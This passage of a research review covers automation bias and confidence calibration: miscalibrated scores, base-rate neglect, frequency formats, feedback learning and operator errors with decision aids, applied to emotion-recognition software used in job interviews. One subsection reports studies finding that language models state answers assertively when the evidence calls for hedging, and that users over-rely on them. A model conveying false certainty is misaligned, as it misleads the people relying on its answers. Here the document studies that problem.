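| Underconfident, no support | 29% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Underconfident, with support | 76% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated, no support | – | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
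| Well calibrated, with support | – | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |

Knowing about the overconfidence made people accept less wrong advice and reject more right advice. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the small rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. People lost trust in the system's answers as well as its scores. Their average rating of its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the system was still right 70% of the time.

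A warning that scores run 10 points too high does not show which photographs the system gets wrong. Someone who subtracted 10 points from every score would still rank the photographs in the same order, and would change a decision only where the lower score was no longer enough to convince them. Participants reacted much more strongly, and the share of advice they adopted fell from 70% to 46%. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example was a system that shows 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as wide as the real one.

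This is close to what an employer would do under the safeguard, and an interviewer might well react the same way to a talk about inflated anger scores. An interviewer who stops believing correct "angry" labels does the candidate no harm, but in a clinic that uses a classifier to flag possible depression, the same reaction could leave someone without help.

### Neglecting the base rate

Even a well-calibrated score needs correcting when the base rate changes, and people tend to give the base rate too little weight, an error psychologists call base rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate it with breast cancer screening. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of the other women. A woman with a positive result has only about a 7% chance of having cancer. Even doctors often put the chance at 80%, confusing the share of cancers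 that the test detects with the share of positive results that are cancers.

Von Felten and colleagues studied what happens when a classifier has the wrong base rate built in. Their experiment used the common cold, influenza and dengue fever. The researchers told participants that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with advice from a model trained on equal numbers of each disease, and 60 with advice from a model trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each model's advice was right exactly half the time.

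Advice from the dengue-heavy model doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the effect of advice from the balanced model. Over the 60 patients, participants also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice. The trials never revealed the true disease, so participants learned the model's tendency to favor dengue through repetition.

With the balanced model, participants initially chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 colds. Von Felten and colleagues take this lower rate as evidence that people did not neglect the base rate for dengue. But six cases in Europe would justify almost no dengue diagnoses. Participants may have assumed that a test with dengue among its three answers would include many cases of it. An interviewer could likewise assume that anger is common because the software has a button for "angry".

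Many participants also noticed a problem with the dengue-heavy model, and reacted as they did to the overconfident system in the photograph experiment. They corrected their own mistakes after receiving correct advice much less often than with the balanced model (relative AI reliance of 0.12 against 0.55). Their relative self-reliance was higher (0.75 against 0.58).

### Percentages, frequencies and words

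One proposed remedy is to replace percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts of people. For example, of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader only has to compare 8 with 107. The interviewer's version would be "of 100 candidates with this score, about 8 feel angry".

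In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), Cao, Liu and Huang compared formats for confidence scores with 50 people who had no medical training. They taught participants the warning signs of skin cancer, then asked them to judge 15 images of skin lesions before and after seeing advice from a neural network, which was right on 12. One group saw no confidence score, a second saw the raw score as a percentage, a third saw a calibrated percentage, and a fourth saw the calibrated score as a frequency. For example, instead of a score of 72% for "benign", the fourth group read that the network would call 72 of 100 such lesions benign and be correct on 51 of them.

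Participants switched to the network's answer more often when its confidence was higher, but only when they saw that confidence in the frequency format. With either percentage format, the score had no detectable effect on switching. The format also affected how participants' confidence changed when they and the network agreed on a wrong answer. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 13 points among those who saw no score and by 10 points among those who saw the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points among those who saw the frequency format.

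Showing confidence as a frequency did not stop people from following wrong advice. When participants started with the right answer and the network was wrong, they switched in 8 of 18 cases without a score, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the calibrated percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Participants also did not feel that they understood the frequency better than the percentages. An employer who chose between formats using a course questionnaire could therefore miss the one that changed behaviour.

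The display's wording may explain part of the effect. If a score of 72% for "benign" is calibrated, 72 of 100 lesions with that score are benign, and the network would predict "benign" for all 100 because they have the same score. But the display multiplies the 72% by itself to get 51, so someone who skims it could conclude that the chance of the lesion being benign is about one in two. A plain "72 of 100" would be less discouraging and might have worked less well.

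Participants in the experiment knew that only 20% of cases were cancer, but their first answer was "cancer" in 59% of all cases. They may have neglected the base rate, or decided that missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm. An interviewer who worries about hiring someone hostile could reason the same way, and a better display of the probability would not change which mistake he considers worse.

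Cao, Liu and Huang changed what people saw but didn't teach them how to use it. A course could teach interviewers to convert a percentage into counts themselves, starting with an imagined 1,000 candidates. Von Felten and colleagues point out that natural frequencies still require some mental arithmetic, so they described the diseases in words such as "very rare". An interviewer would also need to know the base rate among the employer's own candidates, which no number format can supply.

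Percentages have another problem, which is that people do not weigh them at face value. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A standard formula for the perceived weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of people in the United States, a score of 82% has the weight of about 70%, and a score of 8% has the weight of about 14%. An interviewer who converted an inflated score into a correct "8%" might still treat anger as nearly twice as likely as it is.

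Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond better to scores adjusted for how they distort probabilities in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* In one task, 150 people saw rain forecasts and stated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and could revise their decisions after seeing the chance that a borrower would repay. Calibration cut the scores' average error by about nine tenths in both tasks, but participants' decisions followed the calibrated scores no more closely than the uncalibrated ones. Decisions did follow the scores more closely when the researchers also shifted the calibrated scores to offset the distortion, for example by showing 90% when the true chance was 80%. Participants' ratings of trust in the system did not differ between these versions.

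Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely decisions agreed with the score, and closer agreement does not make a decision better. In a job interview, their correction would also work against training in how to read scores. An interviewer who had learned to read 90% as nine chances in ten would be wrong if the software had raised the score from 80% to help him interpret it.

Verbal labels avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Fregosi and colleagues chose them because people disagree about what percentages mean. Earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. But "highly confident" does not correspond to any fixed rate of being right, so an interviewer cannot check it against results. If half of the candidates whom a system called "probably angry" turned out to be angry, the interviewer could not tell whether the label had been accurate.

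### Reading a language model's confidence

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) observes that users do not normally ask a language model to add a confidence score to its answer. They judge its confidence from its phrasing and adjust how much they rely on it. The paper cites two experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved users' trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

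The expressions are often unreliable, however. According to *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), language models still tend to make assertive statements when the evidence calls for a hedge or no answer. The study distinguishes three ways a model can express doubt: using a word such as "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a low number on a scale. An interviewer may recognise only the number as a confidence score. If a model writes "the candidate is angry", the statement implies near certainty but gives him no percentage to question.

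*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds over-reliance in languages other than English too. It also cites earlier work finding that people rely more on models that seem human and on models that explain their answers, though neither trait makes an answer more likely to be right. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) recommends that models express doubt in more human ways, so that users understand it intuitively. That could help if models hedged more when they were more likely to be wrong. Otherwise, more natural phrasing would only make the wrong level of confidence more persuasive. A course for interviewers would have to cover plain assertions as well as percentages, and teach them to treat "is angry" as an output whose confidence score is missing.

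### Learning from feedback

None of these people had much chance to find out how often the scores were right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people given that chance can correct for misleading scores. (This Li did not run the photograph experiment.) They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then a system's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned the truth. Each did this 50 times and earned one cent per correct judgement.

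The dots were a cover story, because the colours were equally common and participants could succeed only by learning what the scores meant. The system was right half the time. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four mappings from confidence to correctness. The table gives the median score for right and wrong answers under each mapping, calculated from the study's settings, and how often participants correctly judged whether the system was right.

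| Mapping | Median score when right | Median score when wrong | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who started with an overconfident system accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They also got better at recognising its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything.

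Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model of how a participant turns the displayed score c into a belief v, the probability that the system is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Both sides are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds used earlier to correct for base rates. The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief at every score, and w is sensitivity to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes each score at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w believes the system less when its score is higher. On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they believed that an answer with a score of 50% had about a 65% chance of being right.

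After each trial the participant compares belief with outcome. If g is 1 when the system was right and 0 when it was wrong, the prediction error is δ = g − v, and the two numbers change as follows:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × ln(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w set the size of each step, and they differ for right and wrong answers. This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first used to explain conditioning. For example, a participant with an overconfident system starts with b = 0.62 and w = 0.60 and sees a wrong answer with a score of 80%. The study's estimated learning rates for this case are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity.

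1. The log-odds of the score are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386.
2. The log-odds of the belief are 0.62 + 0.60 × 1.386 = 1.45, so v is 81%.
3. The system was wrong, so δ = 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.
4. The new trust is 0.62 − 0.46 × 0.81 = 0.25.
5. The new sensitivity is 0.60 − 0.05 × 0.81 × 1.386 = 0.54.
6. At the next score of 80%, the log-odds of the belief are 0.25 + 0.54 × 1.386 = 1.00, so v is 73%.

When the score is 80%, one confident mistake lowers people's belief in the answer from 81% to 73%. Belief also falls when the score is 50%, from 65% to 56%, because most of the change is in baseline trust. Right answers from the same system mainly raise sensitivity to the score, with a learning rate of 0.55. After 50 trials, trust had fallen to about −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8, so belief was 13% at a score of 50% and 88% at a score of 80%. Participants had learned to dismiss middling scores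 while still using high ones. People in the photograph experiment had not learned to do this from the warning.

The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were non-learners, meaning that their accuracy over the last 20 trials was no higher than 60%, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The learners ended with an average sensitivity of −2.15, which means they had learned to read the scale in reverse. The non-learners ended at 0.01, having stopped using the score without discovering that it was informative in the opposite direction. Their sensitivity hardly changed in response to the system's errors, with a learning rate of 0.015 compared with 0.50 for the learners.

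Scores could be reversed in an interview. If nervous candidates smiled harder than relaxed ones, candidates with higher "happy" scores would tend to be less happy. On this evidence, many interviewers would not learn this even with perfect feedback.

Feedback can also do lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated system had answered a question correctly, then told them whether it had. One group saw 60 answers whose confidence was a good guide to whether they were correct. Another saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers given with high confidence, then 45 more with reliable confidence. After the five errors, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first, and correctly judged whether the system was right 78%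 of the time, compared with 89%. They also earned less per question, 4.0 cents compared with 5.2.

In a follow-up, a single confident error had no clear effect on bets, but three lowered them. Groups that saw seven or nine errors became better judges of the system again over the last 20 questions, though they still bet less than people who had seen none. A trainer who wants to show interviewers that the software can fail would therefore have to choose the number of failures carefully and follow them with enough ordinary cases for trust to recover.

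### Whether interviewers could learn this way

Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can recalibrate scores in their heads, developers could accept some miscalibration and concentrate on helping people work with the system. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should fix the scores. The choice depends largely on whether operators receive the kind of feedback that let people recalibrate in the dot experiment. An interviewer who sees "angry, 82%" receives very little, because nobody tells him later whether the candidate was angry. He won't see rejected candidates again, and a hired candidate's good temper a month later is weak evidence of her mood in the interview. He could ask her during the interview, but her answer is useful as feedback only if he already believes it.

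The operator's situation most closely resembles the practice in the first photograph experiment, where people saw ten answers and scores without learning which answers were correct. They recognised miscalibration no more often than chance. They could compare the system only with their own opinions, so it would seem reliable whenever it shared their mistakes. The dengue experiment suggests that longer exposure could make this worse, because the operator's own first impressions gradually come to follow the system's habits.

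An employer could provide feedback by having interviewers judge recorded interviews with the software's scores on screen, then revealing the right answer after each. Fifty trials in the dot experiment took about nine minutes, so this need not take long. But in that experiment, right answers nearly always had higher scores than wrong ones (an AUC above 0.99), and someone who knew how the scores related to accuracy could have judged the system correctly 97% of the time. Scores for right and wrong answers might be much more similar in the voice software whose "angry" outputs were right 48% of the time in its vendor's own example. Interviewers would then learn much less from a single error and need many more examples to learn the pattern.

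An interviewer would also have to learn from rarer events. In the earlier illustration, 116 of 10,000 candidates received a score of 90% for anger, so he would meet about 4,300 candidates before seeing that score 50 times. A trainer could save time by choosing recordings in which half the faces look angry, but the interviewer would then learn what a score means at that rate. At work, where raters would call 2% of faces angry, he would trust high scores far too much. A set with the true base rate would avoid this error but would need thousands of recordings to include enough angry faces.

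The dot experiment has two other limitations. Participants had no useful evidence of their own, whereas an interviewer also has the candidate's words and manner and must decide how much weight to give the score beside them. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it cannot show whether people retain what they learned. In the photograph experiment, where participants could also use their own judgement, ten trials of feedback and an explicit warning did not improve accuracy on the 30 photographs that immediately followed.

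## Why operators follow outputs they know to be fallible

Knowing that a system makes mistakes does not stop people from following its wrong outputs. Operators in several fields have followed them even when they had been warned about errors and had a reliable way to catch them.

### Following an aid against accurate gauges

In experiments from the 1990s, reported to NASA in *Automation*, Skitka had 80 students each complete eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half of the students worked alone, and the other half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended a response.

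The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The aided students knew from the start that it could fail in both ways. They also knew that the gauges and map were always accurate, and all of them still remembered this at the end. So whenever the aid and a gauge disagreed, they had no reason to doubt the gauge.

On average, the aided students followed the wrong instruction on 3.92 of the 6 occasions. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six. The aided students also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while students without the aid missed only 0.18, so the events were easy to notice for anyone watching for them.

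The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so excessive faith in the aid cannot explain why they followed it. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions had been right. The true figure was 94% in both cases, so they believed that the aid failed about three times as often as it did.

They still did better with the aid than without it. The table splits the 100 events by what the aid did. The 6.0 follows from the other numbers in its column.

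| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

A student who ignored the aid would have avoided its 12 failures but given about 11 fewer correct responses on the other events. Training that only reduced reliance on the aid could therefore have lowered accuracy. But the students also gained very little from their gauges. The aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses, only 0.7 more than someone would have given by following every instruction from the aid and looking at nothing else.

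The benefit depended on how rarely the aid failed. Each correct instruction added about 0.13 correct responses on average, and each failure removed about 0.52. If students had relied on the aid as heavily when it failed on 20% of events instead of 12%, the gains and losses would have cancelled out. In the example results for the voice software described earlier, more than half of the "angry" labels were wrong. But an employer would need to know how well interviewers judge anger unaided, and which kind of mistake does more harm, before telling them to ignore such labels.

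### Not looking, discounting, or leaving it to the machine

A student who pressed the wrong button may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and given it less weight than the aid. He may also have felt that watching the gauges was no longer his job. Each explanation would call for different training.

The evidence for shifted responsibility comes from Skitka's questionnaire. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" also followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). However, they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so students who had neglected their gauges may simply have been describing what they had done. People also shift responsibility to human partners. Skitka's report cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more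 than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Doubt helped a little. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's summary of the results states the opposite, but the table of correlations is clear. The average student had plenty of doubt and still made about four commission errors out of six.

To distinguish discounting contradictory readings from failing to look at them, Skitka gave participants all the readings directly. In one written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down. The stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges varied between 50% and 90% across these choices, and the nearest airport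 was either close or far. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Because the reliabilities balanced out over the 18 choices, a general preference for the computer would have produced a positive average.

The average was 0.01. Students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no clear preference when the two were equally reliable. Averages were also close to zero in scenarios about an overheating car engine (−0.01) and a nuclear reactor (0.04). Skitka concluded that people do not discount other evidence when they have it in front of them. On this account, the students in the flight simulation followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges.

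In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated a problem that called for action and the other indicated that all was well. Students also tended to follow the source that called for action, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. This preference for action was strongest when failing to shut down the reactor could release radioactivity. It disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant getting out in a dangerous part of town.

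This preference could account for some of the commission errors in the flight simulation, because the aid's wrong instructions were always to press a button, while the gauges usually indicated that no action was needed. An interviewer faces a similar imbalance, since of the labels "angry" and "neutral", only "angry" suggests that he should do something. Turning a candidate down has almost no consequences for him personally, whereas he may have to work with a hostile colleague for years. He could reject her because of a label he considers unreliable, for the same reason that students shut down a reactor based on the less reliable instrument.

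The scenarios made good judgement unusually easy. Students did not have to operate a joystick, and the question gave the reliability of both sources as percentages. The interviewer has no such percentages for the software or for this candidate's account of herself. An average near zero can also hide opposite tendencies. In the aircraft scenario, the students' individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

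### Checking without taking it in

If commission errors came only from a failure to look, an employer could prevent them by making interviewers look. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what people looked at before they made such errors. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm sounded, the student had to identify the failed part and order the right repair while logging carbon dioxide levels every minute and responding to a signal on the screen.

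One group of 14 students diagnosed every fault unaided. Each of the other three groups had a different version of an automated aid. The simplest gave a diagnosis, the next added a list of actions to take, and the third carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Over about two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next one.

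Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The version of the aid made no clear difference, with 6, 7 and 5 students following the wrong diagnosis in the three groups.

Readings in this simulation stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could see who had opened the readings that contradicted the aid. Seven of the 18 students had not opened all of them. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to discover the error but still ordered the wrong repair.

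While the aid was right, students who would later catch its error spent as long on each reading as students who would later miss it. When the diagnosis was wrong, the first group slowed down and the second kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing, because the second group had the contradictory numbers on screen but may not have taken them in. Some may instead have noticed the conflict but discounted the numbers and trusted the aid. Mouse-click data cannot distinguish between these explanations. After a second experiment, the researchers concluded that incomplete checking, discounting and inattentive looking can each lead to commission errors.

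The mixture varies between studies. Manzey and colleagues summarise two experiments from 2008 with a similar task, in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, most of them without checking it fully. The form of the advice also affects how people respond to contradictory evidence. In a 2001 study, pilots who received a wrong report about where ice had formed on their aircraft tended to follow it even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. The effect was stronger when the system also recommended what to do. The capsule experiment found no such difference between its three aids, so it is unclear whether software that displays "reject" would mislead interviewers more than software that displays "angry".

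The 11 students who checked everything are the most troubling result for the interview. An employer can require an interviewer to look at the candidate, ask how she is feeling, and tick a box to confirm he did both. But he could do all of this with his mind already made up, hear her say "I was concentrating", and move on to the next question at his usual pace.

### How attention moves away from the evidence

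In 2010, Dietrich Manzey and Raja Parasuraman proposed a model that traces both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

1. The interviewer starts with some inclination to leave the judging to the software. The inclination is stronger if the software has been reliable and consistent, and if he generally thinks well of technology.
2. Other work competes for his attention. He has to listen, take notes and plan his next question, so he saves effort where it seems safe and pays less attention to the candidate's manner. He may not realise that he is doing this.
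3. His picture of the candidate now depends more on the screen and less on her.
4. If the label is right, nothing goes wrong. He has saved effort at no cost, which strengthens the inclination he started with.
5. If the label is wrong, he is likely to act on it, or to miss something that it failed to flag. If he discovers the mistake, he becomes more careful.

The model explains how someone can know a system's error rate and still be unprepared for its next error. The rate describes long-run performance, but steps 4 and 5 depend on recent outcomes. If a system is right 94% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that its next 18 outputs are all correct is about one in three. An operator could easily see such a run and conclude from it that checking is a waste of time.

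The capsule experiment showed part of this process. Over the three 40-minute sessions with the aid, students opened fewer and fewer of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. They cut back on extra evidence first, and throughout they opened about 93.5% of the readings strictly necessary to confirm a diagnosis. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that two readings could confirm, but 91.1% for faults that were harder to check because students also had to intervene in the system and watch the result. The shortfall was largest among students whose aid did the most for them, most of whom opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

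For the interviewer, a follow-up question is the equivalent of a difficult check. Asking the candidate whether something is wrong takes time and may embarrass them both, while glancing at her face takes no effort. If he behaves like the students, he will give up the question first, although her answer is better evidence than her expression.

Seeing an aid fail can limit complacency. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid had stronger effects than good experience with it. Similarly, in the betting experiment described earlier, a few confident errors lowered people's trust for a long time. But people can only learn from an error if they find out about it. In the capsule, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. An interviewer who rejects a candidate who was only concentrating gets no such signal, so step 4 of the model follows when step 5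 should.

### Experts at a familiar task

The participants in the Skitka and Manzey studies were students doing unfamiliar tasks. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. These participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists routinely make this estimate before genetic tests, which can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

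Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images again after a two-week break with a neural network's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The estimates came from a working network, not a script, and were very accurate on about half of the images but had substantial errors on the rest.

With the network's help, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, but they also made commission errors. To count these, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% tumour-cell threshold as the true value. That threshold is the minimum for one common form of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, experts moved to the network's side of the threshold from the side they had chosen alone. The move corrected a wrong answer in 29 cases and replaced a correct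 answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all aided judgements.

The 7% is close to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, but it does not measure how often experts give in to wrong advice. Its denominator of 560 judgements includes many in which the network was right or the expert had been wrong to begin with. Dividing by only the cases in which a correct expert faced wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues recommend, would have given a higher rate. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the network. Estimates of tumour percentage are known to vary widely, and someone who answers 24% one week could easily answer 27% two weeks later. The experiment had no control group that did both rounds without the network, which would have shown how often this happens.

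Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the network, whether or not the estimate crossed the threshold:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

A value of 0 means the expert kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the network's. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the network's estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average was 0.51, so experts gave the network's estimates about as much weight as their own. They gave the network's estimate less weight when it was worse than theirs, but still moved towards it.

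The researchers call this anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimate towards it. Anchoring can be rational, because splitting the difference with an honest, independent adviser is generally a good policy and would reduce the average error if the adviser were about as accurate as the expert. But if the true value in the example was 20%, the compromise of 30% is on the wrong side of the threshold. An expert can therefore make a commission error without trusting the machine more than himself. An interviewer who thinks "probably calm", reads "angry, 82%" and settles on "a bit tense" has made the same compromise, which may be enough to drop the candidate below the cut-off for the next round.

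The experiment cannot show whether the network's figure changed how the tissue looked to the experts or only how they combined two numbers. The difference matters for training because someone who is only averaging can learn to give the output less weight. But if the output affects perception, an interviewer who knows the label is unreliable could look again carefully and still see an angrier face than he would have without it.

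Time pressure did not make wrong reversals more common, with 19 among the 280 judgements made under a countdown and 19 among the 280 made without one. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without, but the cases were so few and varied so widely that the difference may be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that time pressure increased reliance, which averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. This fits the attention model, in which competing demands push people towards the output. A countdown on a single image is also milder pressure than a day's backlog of cases or a full schedule of interviews.

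Experience offered some protection. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-point scale of years in the profession, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. This measure includes reliance on good advice as well as bad, so experienced people may also have rejected useful corrections. Experts who had been more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the network.

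In the aided round, higher confidence went with more reliance on the network. Participants were also more confident in their answers with the network than without it, at 3.64 compared with 3.30 on a five-point scale. Seeing a number similar to their own may have reassured them, or those who adopted the network's estimate may have felt supported by it. An interviewer therefore cannot treat his own certainty as a sign that he has judged the candidate independently, because the label on the screen may have caused it.

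## What training against automation bias achieves

The simplest form of training is a warning. All the capsule students with an aid were warned, and many still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. An employer can also let interviewers meet the classifier's errors during practice, teach them specifically about automation bias, or send them on a general course in AI literacy, which covers what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to question their outputs. In experiments, practice with errors and teaching about automation bias have each reduced one kind of error and left another unchanged. Trials of AI literacy courses have so far had no comparison group, so they can't show what the courses changed.

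### Being warned about failures and meeting them

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning with direct experience of failure. The students in this study also supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then diagnosed the fault and listed the steps for repairing it. The aid could therefore cause omission errors by missing a fault and commission errors by naming the wrong one.

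Twenty-four engineering students took part, one of whom the researchers excluded for not following the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid, after the researchers warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check the system. Half received only this warning, and the aid handled all ten of their practice faults correctly. For the other half, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how many they had caught, so they would learn of a fault even if they had overlooked it.

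A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled every fault correctly except the tenth and thirteenth, which it missed, and the fourteenth, which it misdiagnosed.

At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning (about 8 of 10) noticed nothing before cabin conditions went out of range, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in practice (about 2 of 11). The groups were very small, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap. At the second missed fault, after the warned group had experienced a miss of their own, their figure fell to 22.2%, while the practice group's was 18.2%.

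So people may learn from the first failure whether or not a trainer stages it. When it is staged, nobody gets hurt. But the warned students could learn from their first miss only because they could see a gas level or the cabin pressure drift out of range. An interviewer seldom gets such a signal, so without practice failures he could remain as prone to automation bias as the warned group was at the start.

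Bahner and colleagues also counted the readings students opened in the two minutes before each fault, while the aid still indicated that all was well. Students who had met misses during practice opened 19.1 a minute and the others 14.4. This difference seems to explain why they overlooked fewer faults, although the students who caught the first miss had not been checking measurably more than those who overlooked it. With 23 people, the researchers could easily have failed to detect a real difference. The practice misses may also have taught students to recognise an unannounced fault, and this may have mattered more than how often they looked. A trainer would need to know which it was, because interviewers who should look more often need a different exercise from those who look but do not recognise distress.

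None of this helped students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, at almost the same rate in both groups. The practice misses had not made students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Over the first nine faults, they opened on average 60% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, with no clear difference between the groups. Students' individual habits predicted the outcome much better. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had been opening 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. About a fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to check it, and many students in the later capsule experiment did the same.

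The 74% is harder to interpret because the wrong diagnosis always came last. By then, both groups had seen the aid miss faults during the test, so the last fault did not compare people who had seen the aid fail with people who had not. The result does show that most students still accepted a wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid miss faults in training or during the test. The comparison over the first nine faults is clearer, because only one group had seen the aid fail at that stage.

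### Whether one kind of failure teaches people about another

In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, the practice failures were wrong diagnoses. Students who met them went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. When the aid displayed no fault, however, they monitored the system no more closely than the others. The researchers found this second result in an exploratory analysis. They designed the 2008 experiment partly to see whether the same thing happened with the failures reversed, and found that it did.

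People therefore seem to judge each of a system's functions separately. Bahner and colleagues regard this as a strength, because an alarm that misses faults is not in itself a reason to distrust the diagnoses. But it complicates training, which they recommend should include failures of every function the operator will rely on. They also found that students who made omission errors were no more likely than others to make commission errors. An employer who tests whether interviewers spot distress behind a "neutral" label would learn little about whether they question the label "angry".

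If a trainer plays a recording in which the software shows "neutral" for a candidate who is plainly upset, interviewers would probably remember it and might afterwards watch candidates more closely when the screen gives them no reason to. But on this evidence, the recording would not protect a candidate whom the software labels "angry" when she is only concentrating. To protect her, the course also has to include examples of false "angry" labels.

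Nobody knows whether seeing a classifier fail for one reason leads people to doubt it when it might fail for another. An interviewer who has seen software mistake concentration for anger may still trust the same label when a candidate has partial facial paralysis or is straining to hear. The capsule experiments cannot settle this, because they varied only which function failed. If people learn about each cause separately, a trainer would need examples of every common cause of a false label, and someone would first have to discover those causes.

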